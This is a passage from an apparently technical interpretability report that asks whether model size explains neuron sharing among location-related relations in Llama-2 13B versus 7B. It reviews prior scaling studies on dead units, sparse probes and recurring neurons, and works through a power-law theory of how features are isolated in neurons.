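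Access to those ten runs would give a direct estimate of how much the location group varies by chance at 7B, but it wouldn't be enough to establish an effect of size. Even if the single 13B matrix were the most unusual of the eleven, the p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The ten runs were also trained on 210 billion tokens, so they may differ from Meta's own 7B model in more than their seed.

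## Does model size itself change how neurons are shared?

Model size seems to change what neurons respond to, but the known trends are gradual and don't predict a location group like the one in Llama-2 13B. In several model families, larger models have more neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, though most of their neurons remain hard to interpret. The studies that found these trends didn't count the neurons that two relations share, so they are only indirect evidence about the overlap matrices.

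### Why might a smaller model share more?

According to the capacity hypothesis, a model with fewer neurons has to fit more features into each one, so unrelated relations would share neurons more often and interfere with each other more. Liu and colleagues argue that some neurons in both models must serve several relations, because the number of neurons is finite and the number of possible relations is vast. They also attribute the stronger neuron interference in the 7B model to its smaller capacity, though they name other possible causes, such as starting weights and data order.

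The hypothesis depends on how many features each model represents. If both models represented a million features, the 7B model would have 2.8 features per neuron and the 13B model 1.8, so the larger model would be less crowded. But if the 13B model represented 1.57 million features, it would also have 2.8 per neuron. Extra neurons reduce crowding only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

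The ablation results partly support the hypothesis. Disabling other relations' neurons affects most relations less in the 13B model than in the smaller one, but the location group has more overlap in the larger model.

### Could a larger model share more?

Alternatively, the larger model may form a more general representation of location and use it for cities, countries, continents and constellations. Overlap would then rise because the relations share a feature, not because the model is short of neurons. Liu and colleagues don't propose this as an effect of size, but they suggest that information about countries helps the 13B model predict continents.

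The two ideas mostly concern different pairs of relations, so both could be true.

| | Capacity hypothesis | General location representation |
|---|---|---|
| Why a neuron is in two sets | It responds to two unrelated features | It responds to something both relations involve |
| Pairs most affected | Unrelated relations | Relations about places |
| Overlap in a larger model | Lower | Higher |

An overlap count can't distinguish the two kinds of neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same ambiguity for probes. A neuron that responds to nearly every example of a feature but also to many other inputs may be polysemantic, or the model may represent something more general than the researcher was looking for.

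Some evidence makes a general representation of location plausible. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, identified neurons for concepts such as "cat" and compared their activation patterns with human representations inferred from behaviour. They found that language models organise concepts in hierarchies that people recognise, such as "dog" under "animal". "City" and "country" could fall under "location" in the same way. But a model of either size could have such a hierarchy, so this finding doesn't explain why the location group appears only in the 13B model.

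### What did earlier studies of size find?

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the hidden units of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a unit is either active or completely off. The researchers ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through the models and looked for "dead" units, which were never active.

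Larger models had more dead units, and their remaining units were active less often. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of units were dead. All the layers with many dead units were in the first half of the network. Some dead units may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the test text.

The first half also contained many token detectors, units that respond almost only to a few related tokens, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". A unit counted as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The 66B model had 5,351 detectors. No layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not.

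Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns, such as words, and that these are few enough for a large model to give some of them their own neurons. Later layers represent finer meanings, which far outnumber the available neurons. If this is right, adding neurons reduces sharing mainly in the early layers, whereas relation neurons are mostly in the middle layers.

OPT models below 6.7 billion weights had many neurons that switched on and off at particular positions in a text, regardless of its content. Together, these neurons could identify a token's position quite precisely. The larger OPT models had no such neurons and relied on broader patterns, such as neurons active only beyond a certain point in the text. So a larger model can replace specific neurons with more general ones, although this example concerns position in a text and is only weak evidence about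 how models represent places.

The OPT results also suggest that not every difference between models is due to size. The 350M model had no dead units, although smaller and larger models did. It was also the only one that normalised each token's vector after the attention and feed-forward blocks instead of before them.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study how seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, represent over 100 features in ten categories, including languages, parts of speech, and facts about people such as occupation. A sparse probe can use only a limited number of hidden units, here between 1 and 256. If a probe with one unit recognises French text almost as well as a probe with 256, the model represents "French" sparsely.

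Representations became sparser with size on average, but the features behaved differently.

| Feature | Change in larger models |
|---|---|
| Programming languages and facts about people | Fewer units needed |
| Parts of speech and compound words | Little change |
| Some of the simplest features of the text, such as capitalisation | Sometimes more units needed |

Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations. Models may learn features in order of usefulness, so that only larger models have neurons for the rarer ones. A larger model may also split a feature that a smaller one represents as a whole. For example, if a smaller model has one neuron for text in capitals, a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting in online posts.

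Splitting would tend to make a general location group less likely, because a larger model might separate cities from countries. It would also make models harder to compare using the same labels, because a label such as landmark_country could match the features of one model well but combine several features of another.

Sparsity is also an imperfect measure of sharing. If a group of neurons identifies athletes but no single neuron does, the model may have spread "athlete" over polysemantic neurons, or it may have separate neurons with clear meanings, such as one for footballers and another for basketball players.

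The two studies disagree about where in the network neurons are shared most. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers, and seemingly dedicated neurons mainly in the middle layers. Voita and colleagues found dedicated token detectors and unused neurons in the first half. The studies used different models and measures, and the highest numbers of unused neurons come from models far larger than any in the Pythia study. We can't simply infer how size affects Llama-2's relation neurons from results for another part of a network.

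Gurnee and colleagues also disabled one neuron that responds to French in each of two models. This raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model has about 44 times as many hidden units, and the effect was about 40 times smaller.

If the effect of disabling a neuron were inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the model, disabling 3,000 in Llama-2 13B would do about 64% as much damage as in the 7B model. Relations in the 13B model could then look better separated because the same ablation removes a smaller share of the network. This is a rough extrapolation from one French neuron in each model, but it weakens the ablation evidence for the capacity hypothesis.

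### Which neurons recur across models?

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how neurons change with model size in the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, up to about 30 billion weights. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", hidden units with similar activation patterns in separately trained models. We call them "recurring neurons" here to reduce confusion. A recurring neuron has a counterpart in another model, whereas the neurons in an overlap matrix are shared by two relations within one model.

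To find recurring neurons, they compared two models of similar size from different families.

1. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through both models.
2. The models divide text into tokens differently, so they aligned the tokens at the boundaries that both models have in common.
3. They calculated the correlation between the activations of every hidden unit in one model and every hidden unit in the other.
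4. They kept a pair of units only if each was the other's closest match.

For example, if unit A in the first model correlates best with unit B in the second, but B correlates better with unit C in the first, A and B are not a match.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. Dravid and colleagues therefore tested whether the rule alone produces matches. Models with random weights had few matches, and the number showed no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that the activations no longer came from the same text. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, and the number again did not increase steadily with size.

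In trained models, the number of recurring neurons R grew with the number of hidden units N according to a power law:

R = c × N^α

Here c is a constant that depends on the models, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many hidden units would therefore have about 3.2 to 5 times as many recurring neurons, and their share of all hidden units would be about a third to a half as large.

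The curves fit the data closely, with R² values of about 0.99, but each language-model curve has only three to six points. A straight line on logarithmic axes can fit so few points well even if the true relationship is somewhat different. Stronger evidence is that the exponents stayed in a narrow range when the researchers accepted matches among each unit's several closest neighbours instead of only the closest.

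The earlier comparison of GPT-2 models with different seeds also found a lower share of recurring neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, but their number was lower too, rather than higher, at about 1,200 compared with 1,500. That study, unlike this one, rejected weak matches, so whether the number of recurring neurons rises with model size may depend on how strictly they are defined.

### Do recurring neurons become more selective?

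Dravid and colleagues also measured how selective each neuron's output is. They compared the neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary, then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. A neuron that strongly promotes "Paris", "France" and "French" but hardly affects other tokens would score higher than one with small effects on thousands of tokens.

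The average score of recurring neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero at every size. Dravid and colleagues call this growing gap the "neuron polarization effect".

The score measures what a neuron promotes, not what activates it. A neuron could promote a small group of tokens in response to several unrelated inputs. So the result supports the claim that recurring neurons become more selective, but doesn't establish that each responds to only one thing.

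They also looked at the 20 passages that most activated each recurring neuron. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages came from code and mathematics, and fewer from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so greater exposure to code can't explain the change. Randomly chosen neurons without a match showed no similar shift.

Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one neuron in Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. This method found almost all the JavaScript, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items found. A non-recurring neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored only 0.09. The difference is large, but it comes from a single neuron of each kind.

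Factors other than size also influence these trends. Most of the vision models that Dravid and colleagues tested had exponents in the same range, but in one family, DINOv3, the number of recurring neurons did not rise steadily with size. They suspect this may be because DINOv3's training puts extra constraints on the model's intermediate representations.

### Why would they become a smaller share?

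Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features from the most important to the least, where importance is how much a feature helps the network to make accurate predictions. The importance of the feature with rank r is

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

so it falls steadily with rank.

A feature's isolation score, s_r, measures how much the feature dominates the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variance in that neuron's output that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else. If the feature contributes 6 units of variance, other features contribute 2 and noise contributes 1, the score is 6/(2 + 1) = 2.

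The network chooses the scores that maximise

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r)

subject to the limit

Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The limit means that a network with twice as many neurons has twice as much isolation to distribute. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 increases log(1 + s) by 0.69, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.10.

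At the best allocation, a little more isolation would be equally valuable for every feature that has any. This gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β). A feature produces a recurring neuron if its score is at least some threshold τ, so the number of recurring neurons is about

R = r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β)

which also grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Since β is greater than 1, this is slower than the growth in neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 2 and 1.4.

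The table shows the result for a hypothetical case with β = 2, τ = 3 and a cut-off of 100 in the smaller network.

| | Smaller network | Network with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off rank, r₀ | 100 | about 200 |
| Score of feature 10 | 99 | 399 |
| Score of feature 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Score of feature 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Score of feature 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurring neurons | 50 | 100 |

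The number of recurring neurons doubles while the total quadruples, so their share halves. The most important features also become much cleaner, which matches the rise in selectivity. Feature 250 has no neuron of its own in either network and remains mixed with other features.

The threshold matters because isolated features are easier to match between networks. If a feature has the same score s in both networks, and the rest of the two neurons' activity is unrelated, the neurons' activations have a correlation of s/(1 + s). The correlation is 0.75 when s is 3 and 0.2 when s is 0.25.

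The derivation assumes that separately trained networks learn much the same features in the same order of importance. It also assumes that features always outnumber neurons and grow in number at least as fast, so extra neurons don't make a model less crowded overall. Under these assumptions, a larger network isolates its most important features better, but the average isolation of the remaining features falls towards zero. The simple capacity hypothesis, that every relation becomes better separated as the model grows, doesn't follow from this derivation.

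The evidence for the theory is also weaker than the evidence for the power law. Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently, so the theory can accommodate any exponent below 1. They tested the theory in simulations and recovered the predicted exponents, but had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching method can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces it.

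### How much should change between 7B and 13B?

Dravid and colleagues did not study Llama-2, so the table gives our own extrapolation of their trend. It applies the lowest and highest exponents to the 1.57-fold increase in hidden units.

| Change from 7B to 13B | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recurring neurons | 1.25 times | 1.37 times |
| Their share of hidden units | 20% lower | 13% lower |
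| Their average isolation, according to the theory | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

These changes are probably too small to alter an overlap matrix much. If 10% of the hidden units in the 7B model were recurring, the figure for the 13B model would be between 8.0% and 8.7%, and the share of other neurons would rise from 90% to about 92% at most. Even if relations shared only neurons of one kind, such a shift would hardly change the average overlap.

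A gradual trend could still have a sudden effect on individual features. In the theory, a feature produces a recurring neuron once its score reaches the threshold. Between 20% and 27% of the recurring neurons in the 13B model would belong to features that were below the threshold in the 7B model. If a general feature for "location" were one of those features, the larger model could have a clean location neuron that the smaller one lacked.

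But the theory gives each such feature one dedicated neuron, while the relations in the location group share many neurons. The 13B model would need many location features that cross the threshold at about the same size and each respond to several of these relations. Neurons for individual places, such as Japan, wouldn't be enough, because their AP would be low.

The theory also treats features as uncorrelated, so it can't predict which relations will draw on the same feature, or explain why company_hq, landmark_country, landmark_continent and star_constellation stand out. A general location representation would explain these four relations much better than a shortage or surplus of neurons does. However, there is no direct evidence that such a representation develops between 7 and 13 billion weights, and a 13B model trained from a different seed might not have it.
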